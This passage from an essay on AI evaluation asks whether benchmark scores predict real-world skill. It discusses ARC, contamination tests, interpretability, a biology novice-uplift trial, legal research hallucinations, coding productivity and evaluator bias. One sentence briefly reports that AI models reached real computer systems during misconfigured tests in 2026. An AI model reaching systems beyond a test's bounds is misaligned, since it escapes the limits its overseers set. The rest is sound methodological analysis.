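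Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that such benchmarks would predict much even without this problem. They compared models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and with their results on practical tests such as extracting information from text. The ARC scores followed quite different patterns from the rankings and the practical results. This is evidence against the broad claim that ARC measures how useful a model is, although these votes are not a very good measure of skill either.

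Dhar and colleagues would rather measure breadth directly, as a model's average performance over a distribution Q of tasks:

E_G(M) = average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1. The definition doesn't assume any underlying intelligence, which is an advantage. But someone has to choose Q, and people who disagree about whether a skill is general will also disagree about which tasks belong in Q. The paper also proposes a second measure of generality, which is higher when a model's success is less spread out over tasks of different difficulty. By this formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as "general" as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. So the measure reflects how predictably a model fails and has to be read together with how much the model can do.

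### How anyone can know that a task is unfamiliar

All of these tests assume that the altered task is rarer in the training data than the original, which is hard to check because most developers keep those data secret. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their altered tasks were absent from the training data. If some models had been trained on base-9 arithmetic, the true gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions would be larger than the one they measured.

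Sharma and Chopra use public code to estimate how rare each programming language is. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 11 labelled as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. They add that no developer has a commercial reason to train on these rare languages. That was a good argument before the benchmark existed, but a published benchmark gives developers a reason. Developers could also produce training data easily, because a computer can run any number of generated Brainfuck programs and check their output.

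Fascendini and colleagues looked for signs of memorization more directly by having models complete riddles. A model that continues a riddle word for word has almost certainly seen it, but one that can't may still rely on approximate recall of similar riddles.

Comparing a test's publication date with the end of a model's training data can also help show whether leaked answers explain a result. Hodel and West published their shuffled alphabet before the training data ended for the GPT-4 version in Webb and colleagues' main experiment. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the test without code on an older version, whose training data ended before the publication, and the test with code on a newly shuffled alphabet. Neither change made much difference, so leaked answers probably didn't explain the results.

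Comparing accuracy across several degrees of rarity may give the most convincing evidence. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better in the more common number bases, and that, apart from standard guitar tuning, it did best with the alternative tuning that guitarists use most often. If accuracy falls steadily as conditions become rarer while difficulty stays about the same, the model is probably relying partly on familiarity. If accuracy stays level even in newly invented conditions, a general method is the better explanation. An evaluator can run this comparison without access to training data, but needs several altered versions of each task instead of one.

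### Asking for the rule, and looking inside

Even a correct answer to a new problem doesn't show how the model found it, but asking the model to explain its answer can help. In a test described in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a simpler set of ARC puzzles called ConceptARC and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models' grids were right, their stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other 30%, the rule was either wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was about. An accuracy score would count all of these as successes, but some of them would probably not carry over to a new puzzle about the same concept.

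A stated rule may not be the one the model used, so researchers also study the model's internal activity. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, then transforms them step by step to predict the next piece. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as a particular kind of sum. If the same features are active in two domains, the model may be using one mechanism for both.

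Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that features a model uses for addition are also active in unrelated contexts, such as lists of references. For example, if a journal has published one volume a year since 1960, working out that volume 36 appeared in 1995 requires addition. A model that uses the same features for this as for written sums has something more general than a memory of those sums.

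*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found signs of separate mechanisms in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The study extracted "concept vectors", patterns of activity meant to represent a concept such as "next". The vectors from letter-string analogies differed from those for naming the next item in a list, which suggests that the model represents "next" differently in the two tasks. The model was also less accurate with alphabets further from the usual order, as GPT-4 was. The study notes that the difference in the vectors might have a more mundane cause, such as the printed alphabet in the letter-string prompts. The method may also have missed a pattern that the two tasks share.

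A shared mechanism supports the claim that training in one domain will help in another, because it gives the improvement a way to carry over. But the size of the improvement depends on what else the second domain requires. Suppose that fixing a bug takes two steps. The model has to trace how a value changes, using a mechanism that it also uses in mathematics, and it has to find the right file, which has nothing to do with mathematics. Suppose also that training on mathematics makes the shared step perfect and leaves the other alone:

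| | Tracing the value (shared) | Finding the file (not shared) | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 90% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 90% | 27% | 90% |

In both models, mathematics and debugging share the same mechanism, and the models start with the same debugging score, but training on mathematics raises that score by 3 points in one and 63 in the other. Training could also raise mathematics scores without improving the shared step, for example by teaching the model more theorems.

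Features also often overlap for reasons unrelated to transfer. Mathematics and debugging both involve reading English and recognising numbers, so some features will be active in both even if the tasks share no useful skill. If an evaluator expects to find overlapping features with probability 0.9 when training transfers and 0.6 when it doesn't, finding them gives a Bayes factor of only 1.5 in favour of transfer.

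Researchers can get stronger evidence by suppressing the features that a model uses to trace values in mathematics and checking whether its debugging gets worse. As a control, they could suppress other features that are equally active. If only the first change harms debugging, the model relies on the shared mechanism for debugging rather than merely activating it. This result would apply only to the model as it is now, so researchers would have to train it further on mathematics to learn what that training does. Before doing so, they could predict that Model 2 should gain a lot and Model 1 very little. Equal gains would cast doubt on the explanation that a shared mechanism is responsible.

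## From test scores to practical work

A model with a general method for finding faults in programs may still do little to help a software team. A benchmark gives the model a fault that somebody has already isolated, along with tests for checking the repair. At work, a customer complains that a page sometimes freezes, and the team has to find out when it happens, which of several programs is responsible and whether a repair would break something else.

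Work differs from tests in other ways too. It can take days, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A company may use its own database instead of the tools in the test harness. The person using the model may ask it the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. Some errors also do more harm than others. Answering 95 out of 100 questions correctly is usually an excellent test score, but if each correct answer saves an hour of work and each undetected error adds 30 hours, the same performance adds 55 hours of work overall.

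### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading language models outperformed experts on benchmarks that tested biological knowledge and the ability to plan and troubleshoot experiments. This raised the concern that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models helped novices in an actual laboratory.

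The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They made adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

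The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This is only weak evidence that the models made no difference, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore has a probability of about 0.64 if the models doubled the odds and about 0.95 if they had no effect. That gives a Bayes factor of about 0.67, which would lower an undecided evaluator's belief in a doubling from 50% to 40%. Belief in a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting,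 would fall to about 22%. (This calculation ignores the fact that the group with models did slightly worse.)

People with language models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% without them), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that help from language models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models may therefore have cut people's success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although the estimated probability that they helped is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint.

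The group with models also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These 22 comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be.

One reason for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results may be that experts write the benchmark questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Some laboratory skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

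The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, though this may be because people who were struggling asked for more help.

The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to those models as used by those novices, not to models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer systems may well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and users may have become better at prompting, but the difficulty of learning manual skills from text may last longer.

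The trial is still good evidence that high benchmark scores don't necessarily mean substantial help with laboratory work, since in the same summer models could outperform experts on tests and give novices only modest help, if any. Benchmark scores have risen since then, but neither those scores alone nor the trial shows whether models now help novices more.

### Legal research tools

Companies sold legal research tools based on a similar inference. Language models sometimes hallucinate, inventing court cases or misstating what a court decided. To prevent this, the companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. According to the 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and neither it nor its competitors provided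 clear evidence for such claims.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on just over 200 legal questions that they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%.

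The third tool, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. More than two in five of its complete answers were therefore hallucinations, about as bad as Westlaw's tool, which a comparison of overall rates alone would not show.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so retrieval did help. But a statement can be false even when it links to a real document. When asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that a different judge had decided. In another answer, it described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Legal databases contain many decisions that courts have since overturned or that don't apply in a given place, and search software that looks for similar wording can easily retrieve them.

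These rates are not estimates of how often lawyers receive false answers. The researchers wrote some questions to expose weaknesses, and 22 of the 202 questions contained a false assumption. They also didn't test whether a lawyer would have caught the errors. LexisNexis replied in *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses* that its tool was meant to assist lawyers rather than replace them, and that it outperformed its competitors in the study. The company also repeated its claim about hallucination-free linked citations, which is defensible only if it means the links lead to real documents.

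*Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) advises reading the study with caution because the tools have changed since the researchers tested them in 2024. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covers other products. Law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialised legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. For accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the average specialised tool both scored 80%.

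The answers Vals AI collected in July 2025 are evidence that AI tools had become good at answering legal research questions by then, but they don't show that the tools had become better than lawyers at legal research. Each tool received a single prompt, with no follow-up questions, and the prompt stated which jurisdiction to search. Vals AI also suggests that the lawyers lost marks because they wrote shorter answers, which a client might prefer.

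The results also don't cover the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are all missing from the benchmark. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the published scores may be better than those of legal tools in general.

### More code than releases

A model's skill can carry over to work without producing an equal gain in what the work is for. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completes lines of code, the second edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on a task the developer has assigned. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

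| What the researchers counted | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of apps in their first three months after launch had not increased in any.

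Demirer and colleagues suggest that human work is the bottleneck. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, so extra code is useful only up to a point. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If A is the amount of AI-written code and H is human effort, and both have equal weight, a production function with that elasticity is:

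output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A becomes ten times as large, output rises by 26%, and further increases in A add almost nothing. The equal weights are only for illustration. The limit would rise if AI also took over the reviewing.

This study is not a randomised trial. A developer might adopt an AI tool because a big project is about to start, and the project would account for some of the extra code. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared each developer with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, and they found no difference in trends before adoption. They also had no direct measure of software quality and could not observe most software that companies write for their own use.

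Other estimates vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, and studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that developers' code contributions rose by only 3.6%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different tools and groups of developers. They show that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much more work gets done.

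For cyber skills there is evidence in the other direction, because in 2026 AI models reached real computer systems during misconfigured tests.

### Two sound results that don't join

An evaluator without a study like these may try to combine a benchmark result with a separate workplace study. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how this can lead to a wrong conclusion even if both studies are sound. In one example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. Separately, a law firm finds that its lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. These two results do not establish that the firm's finished memos will almost always be right.

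But suppose the tool's search misses an important case on 20% of requests. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because it supplies the texts and so never tests searching. The firm's study wouldn't reveal it either, because the lawyers were looking for invented citations, and nothing in the draft would show that a case was missing. Both results would be accurate, but a fifth of the finished memos would still have a serious defect.

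Reynolds calls this the non-composition principle and writes it as:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

When an argument makes one inference and then another, having good enough evidence for the intended use of each inference doesn't guarantee good enough evidence for the intended use of the combined argument.

He proposes checking each join by describing what the first study reached and what the second started from, using five fields. For a legal benchmark and a law firm's planned use of a tool, the descriptions might be:

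| Field | The benchmark | The law firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object (what someone evaluates) | A language model | The model with a database, instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Population (the rule for which cases count) | Questions written to certain templates | Research requests on two topics that the firm handles |
| Conditions | A fixed prompt, with the texts supplied | The firm's own database and review procedure |
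| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The two columns differ in every field, even though both could be called "legal tasks". Each difference needs either evidence that it doesn't matter or a further study that connects the two sides. In the biology trial, only the object changed, from a model answering questions to a novice working with a model's help.

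Matching all five fields is still not enough. Suppose that one study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another shows that lawyers catch 90% of the defective drafts from those same systems on the same requests. The following numbers are invented to show how combining the two results could mislead:

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
| --- | --- | --- |
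| Defective drafts out of 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Caught by lawyers | 5 | 76 |
| Defective memos after review | 5 | 4 |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 1 | 8 |

The lawyers catch 81 of the 90 defective drafts, so the average of 90% is correct. But the high-scoring system mostly fails by leaving out a case, which is hard to notice, while the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to check. The combined prediction for the high-scoring system is one undetected defective memo per hundred, but the actual number is five, more than for the system it beat on the benchmark.

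Reynolds explains the error with a formula. Let B be the benchmark score, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one:

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The first study provides the last term, the probability of a defective draft given the benchmark score. The formula also needs the probability that a defect survives review given both the draft and the score, but the second study provides only an average over all the systems. That average is a safe substitute if the score carries no further information about review once we know whether the draft is defective. In the example, this condition fails because the score also indicates which kind of defect to expect.

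### A law firm's test, with hypothetical data

Reynolds works through a longer example with hypothetical data. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for its model, and an Ontario employment law firm considers a research tool built on it. The tool would draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should receive. A lawyer would check every memo line by line.

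The firm tests the whole procedure on 200 past requests of each type. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the legal authorities each memo should cite. A memo has a serious defect if it omits one of these, cites something that can't be found, or cites a passage that doesn't support the point. The firm also runs every request a second time with irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of the search results.

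It decides in advance to tolerate a defect rate of 3%. A claim is supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo has an untraceable citation. It is defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation remains. Anything else is unresolved. These are three of the hypothetical results:

| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
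| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination clauses, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice periods, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

One more defective memo changes the verdict from supported to unresolved, which means that 200 requests were too few to tell, not that the tool failed. Even a tool with a true defect rate of 1%, well within the firm's tolerance, would have only about a 40% chance of passing by producing at most one defective memo in 200. With 400 requests, the firm could allow six defective memos under the same 3% limit, and the same tool would pass about 89% of the time.

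The notice-period result is far from the limit. Lawyers corrected 37 of the 38 defective drafts on termination clauses but only 34 of the 52 on notice periods, which left 18 defective memos. If the firm had tested only termination clauses and assumed that review would work equally well on notice periods, it would have expected one or two. Two of the notice-period memos also contained untraceable citations after review, which alone would have defeated the claim. Both topics belong to employment law, but that would have been a poor reason to expect transfer.

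The firm's study doesn't show whether the developer's benchmark predicts good legal work. It tested only one tool, so the benchmark score was the same for every memo and can't explain why some had defects and others didn't. Finding out whether higher scores lead to fewer defects would require giving the same requests to several tools with different benchmark scores.

### Whether the principle adds anything

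One objection is that validity theory, which concerns what evidence justifies an interpretation or use of a test score, already covered all this. Kane (2013), whose work Reynolds builds on, treats the use of a score as a series of inferences and assumptions that each need support. Anyone who followed Kane's approach fully would have to justify the assumption that one study's conclusion is the next study's starting point.

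Reynolds agrees that his principle doesn't fill a gap in Kane's theory. He replies that Kane's advice about weak links applies once the inferences form a chain, and with AI it is often unclear whether they do. A developer runs the benchmark, a customer studies its own workplace, and somebody else combines the results later. Nobody designed the studies to fit together, so it helps to have a standard way of checking whether they do.

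This is a reasonable answer, but it defends the audit as a practical tool, and there is no evidence yet that the tool works. Reynolds says researchers should compare evaluators' decisions with and without it. He also accepts that the diagnosis depends on how much detail an evaluator uses to describe the studies. If the firm in the review example had recorded "missing case" and "invented citation" as separate outcomes, the problem would have shown up as a mismatch between fields. An evaluator who doesn't think of that distinction could fill in all five fields and find nothing wrong.

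### When a direct test is enough

The Ontario firm wants to know whether reviewed memos on termination clauses are reliable, and it has tested that, so it doesn't need to know whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the direct evidence takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. The benchmark could still help the firm choose which tools to test.

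A firm doesn't need to rely on a transfer claim if it can test the tool directly on a fair sample of the intended work, using the complete procedure, and have someone judge the results independently. This doesn't have to be expensive. The firm could run the tool alongside its normal work for a few weeks without using the output, then authorise only the uses that went well. Even then, the firm has to assume that future requests will resemble past ones. If the supplier changes the model or the database, the firm needs to test the affected parts again.

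In other cases, nobody can test the target directly. A developer deciding what to train next can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Very rare failures take too many cases to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one memo in 10,000 has a certain defect would take about 30,000 memos without that defect. Many safety decisions involve targets that are too dangerous to test. Hong and colleagues could not ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so they used a harmless one, supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. Anyone applying the results to a real attack still has to argue that they would carry over.

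## How evaluators' prior beliefs affect their judgement of evidence

When nobody can test the target domain directly, evaluators have to rely more on their prior beliefs about how far skills transfer. They can legitimately ask for more evidence before accepting an improbable claim, but if they rate the same experiment as better designed when they like its result, they are usually showing bias. It is hard for others to tell which is happening, because either can leave a sceptic unconvinced by a positive result.

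### Where beliefs about transfer come from

Many sceptics of AI transfer start from research on people. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. The improvement carried over only in part, and they concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses of cognitive training. After they corrected for placebo effects and publication bias, the estimated effect of far transfer was about zero.

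This record deserves some weight in judging claims about AI because it includes many experiments with control groups, and because promising early results shrank as the designs improved. But a person in a training study practises for some hours on top of years of other experience, while a model may generate more than a million answers in one reinforcement learning run. The record is also mainly evidence about causal claims. The relevant human evidence for a predictive claim about AI is the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, not the chess studies.

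Game-playing systems suggest an even lower prior. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by one method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. Such systems show that superhuman skill can be confined to one game. They are a poor guide to language models, though, because they started from random parameters and so had no other knowledge for the training to bring out.

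A single language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, so it's reasonable to expect a new model to be good at many things. This breadth is much weaker evidence that learning one skill helped with the others, because the pretraining data may have covered each of them separately.

The closest comparison for a causal claim is the set of training experiments on language models themselves. In those, the same mathematics problems improved some skills in one model and harmed them in another. For a new model and a new target domain, a prior near 50% that the score will rise at all seems easier to defend than 5% or 95%. (A large rise, or one that survives good controls, deserves a lower prior.)

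### The same methods with different results

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) tested whether people judge evidence by its conclusion by asking 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. According to the textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?*, reviewers favoured the manuscripts with positive results and recommended rejecting those with negative ones. They also criticised methods in the negative versions that they accepted without question in the positive ones. A general preference for positive findings could explain the rejections, but it explains less well why reviewers found more flaws in the same methods when the results were negative.

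In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how people's views on the death penalty affected their judgement of evidence about it. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods for half of the students, so that neither conclusion always came with the better design. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. Both also reported holding their original views more strongly after reading the two studies.

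Stephanie Anglin's more recent studies, which HWS News describes in *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025), found that people are more willing to revise their beliefs than psychologists had thought, if the evidence is of high quality. The mixed evidence about the death penalty may have been too weak to change anyone's mind.

Scientists show the effect too. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) first found that advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports as better when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and that the difference was larger among students with strong beliefs. He then wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom about 74 (38%) and 39 (30%) replied. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), each received a report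 of an invented telepathy experiment. Its methods were either good or poor, for example in how well the experimenters had separated the sender from the receiver and whether the judges were blind, and its results were either positive or negative.

Sceptics and parapsychologists both gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their views. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Response rates were low, so the people who replied may have cared more about telepathy than those who didn't, which could have exaggerated the effect.

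Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect of prior beliefs. Doebel and Hassani (2023) reported in a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, that prior beliefs swayed psychological scientists even more than undergraduates. Only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, noticed when an experimental result was weak, but people who are better at finding flaws can still look for them mainly in studies whose results they dislike.

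### When it is reasonable to distrust an unwelcome result

Koehler also gave a Bayesian analysis in which some of this behaviour is defensible. No report describes everything about how a study was done, so a surprising result can indicate a mistake that the report doesn't mention, just as a reading of 60°C in a living room suggests that the thermometer is faulty.

Two evaluators can disagree about the quality of the same report without either making a mistake, because they started with different beliefs about whether transfer is real. Suppose a report says mathematics training improved a model's debugging, and both evaluators agree beforehand that 80% of such experiments are sound. A sound experiment finds an improvement with probability 0.8 if transfer is real and 0.05 if it isn't. The other 20% have a hidden flaw and find an improvement half the time, whether or not transfer is real. After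 reading the result, a sceptic who gave transfer a 5% chance should think there is a 41% chance that the experiment was sound. An optimist who gave transfer a 95% chance should put that figure at 86%.

The sceptic can still go wrong by counting the same doubt twice, once as a low prior and again as a criticism of the methods. The Bayes factor for this result is 0.74/0.14, or about 5.3, which already allows for the 20% of experiments with hidden flaws. It raises the sceptic's belief in transfer from 5% to 22%. If the sceptic first lowers the probability that the experiment is sound from 80% to 41% because the result is improbable, and then calculates the Bayes factor from that lower figure, the factor is only about 2.0 and belief in transfer rises only to 9%.

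This defence applies only to the parts of a study that a reader can't see. If a report states that the judges were blind, an unwelcome result is no reason to rate the blinding as worse. Koehler found that prior beliefs affected general judgements, such as overall methodological quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. We would expect roughly this pattern from reasonable readers, but bias could also produce it, because vague questions leave more room for bias.

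Koehler also argued that scientists should not judge evidence this way. A field with a mistaken belief could mark down every study that contradicts it, and so keep the belief for a long time. An evaluator can reduce this risk by naming the suspected flaw and checking for it. For example, someone who doubts a debugging result because the scoring program may have missed the base model's answers can rescore the saved outputs.

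### Many analysts and one set of data

Beliefs may also influence research earlier, when researchers choose how to analyse their data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 71 teams of social scientists the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences.

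*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the same experiment. Before the analysis, the participating researchers had stated whether they thought immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. Pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes than anti-immigration teams did. The adjusted difference was 0.085 (standard error 0.031), when most estimates were close to zero. Five decisions, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of this difference.

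The evidence is fragile. Only nine teams were against immigration, and the larger figure depends on adjusting for the researchers' academic disciplines. The unadjusted difference was 0.033. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With the error corrected, they found no significant effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that their own conclusions needed no correction.

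Both sides tried many alternative analyses and got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect (p < 0.10) in 88% of 883 models. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models, and according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the effect was significant only in the original analysis and two close variants. Running many robustness checks is therefore not very reassuring if they all keep the choice that critics object to.

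The experiment is good evidence that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data. But it gives little support to the idea that ideology is the main reason, because even in Borjas and Breznau's analysis, ideology and all the control variables together explained only about 7% of the variation between estimates.

AI evaluators have at least as much freedom. They choose the prompts, the number of attempts, the baseline and the scoring program, and changing the scoring program alone can turn a large gain into a small loss. Borjas and Breznau suggest that beliefs could influence such choices fairly innocently, if researchers stop searching when they have a result that makes sense to them. An evaluator who expects a model to debug well and sees a score of 3% will probably check the harness for faults, while one who expected 3% may publish the score without checking.

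### Claiming too much and claiming too little

*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI research encourages people to see general intelligence where there is none. It cites two human tendencies, confirmation bias and anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to things that aren't human). Researchers are also under pressure to publish striking results, and companies to sell their products. As a result, people may ask only how well a finding fits their hypothesis and forget to ask whether they would have seen the same thing if the hypothesis were false.

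Altmeyer and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which attracted a lot of attention for its claim that language models contain maps of the world. The evidence came from linear probes, which are simple regressions, used here to predict a place's coordinates from a model's internal activity. Altmeyer and colleagues fed noisy coordinates mixed with irrelevant data to a small, untrained neural network, and a probe on its activity could still place cities roughly where they belong.

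They then used a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US central bank. A probe could predict inflation from the model's activity, which might suggest that the model understood something about the economy. But the probe also predicted lower inflation from sentences about shrinking numbers of birds, such as a warning against "drifting into dovelation territory", and higher inflation from sentences about growing numbers.

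These useful controls show that a successful probe is weak evidence of understanding, but they don't show that the models lack understanding. The untrained network received the coordinates as input, so it is unsurprising that a probe could recover them, whereas a language model has to get a city's location from text. In the bird test, the problem may be the probe. The researchers had fitted it only to central bank statements, which didn't require it to distinguish prices from doves, and the model might still represent the difference elsewhere.

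Altmeyer and colleagues treat general intelligence as the alternative hypothesis, so whoever claims it bears the burden of proof. This rule is sensible for scientific announcements, but not for deciding whether to guard against a dangerous skill.

People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate AI systems. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the language researcher Samuel Bowman argued that his colleagues, partly in reaction to hype, often described systems as less capable than they were, for example by citing an old model's failure as if it applied to the best current one. Bowman thought this harmed researchers' credibility when they warned about real problems and left people less prepared for what later systems might do. The risk of relying on outdated results has grown as models have improved faster. A 2023 result on GPT-4's arithmetic in base 9 can still help us design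 tests, but it is weak evidence of what the best models can do in 2026.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways in which judging models by human standards can lead evaluators to underrate them. "Auxiliary oversight" means attributing a failure to a lack of competence when something else caused it, such as a tight limit on the length of an answer. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means denying that a model is genuinely competent because people would do the task differently. For example, an evaluator might dismiss a model that reliably adds numbers by combining several rough estimates instead of carrying digits, even though its sums are correct.

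The method still matters for a transfer claim, though, because two methods that agree on ordinary sums may fail on different unfamiliar ones. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an unfamiliar method will fail, or that it will carry over to the same tasks as a human method.

Comparing models with people can lead evaluators to overestimate some of a model's abilities and underestimate others. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human-like terms for language models had become more common. It also questions some assumptions behind these terms, including that models should be evaluated on tests meant for people. A bar exam covers a small part of a lawyer's work, but it is reasonably effective because people who can pass it usually have many other abilities that it doesn't test. A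 model may lack those abilities, or it may have others that the exam doesn't measure.

### Assumptions built into a score

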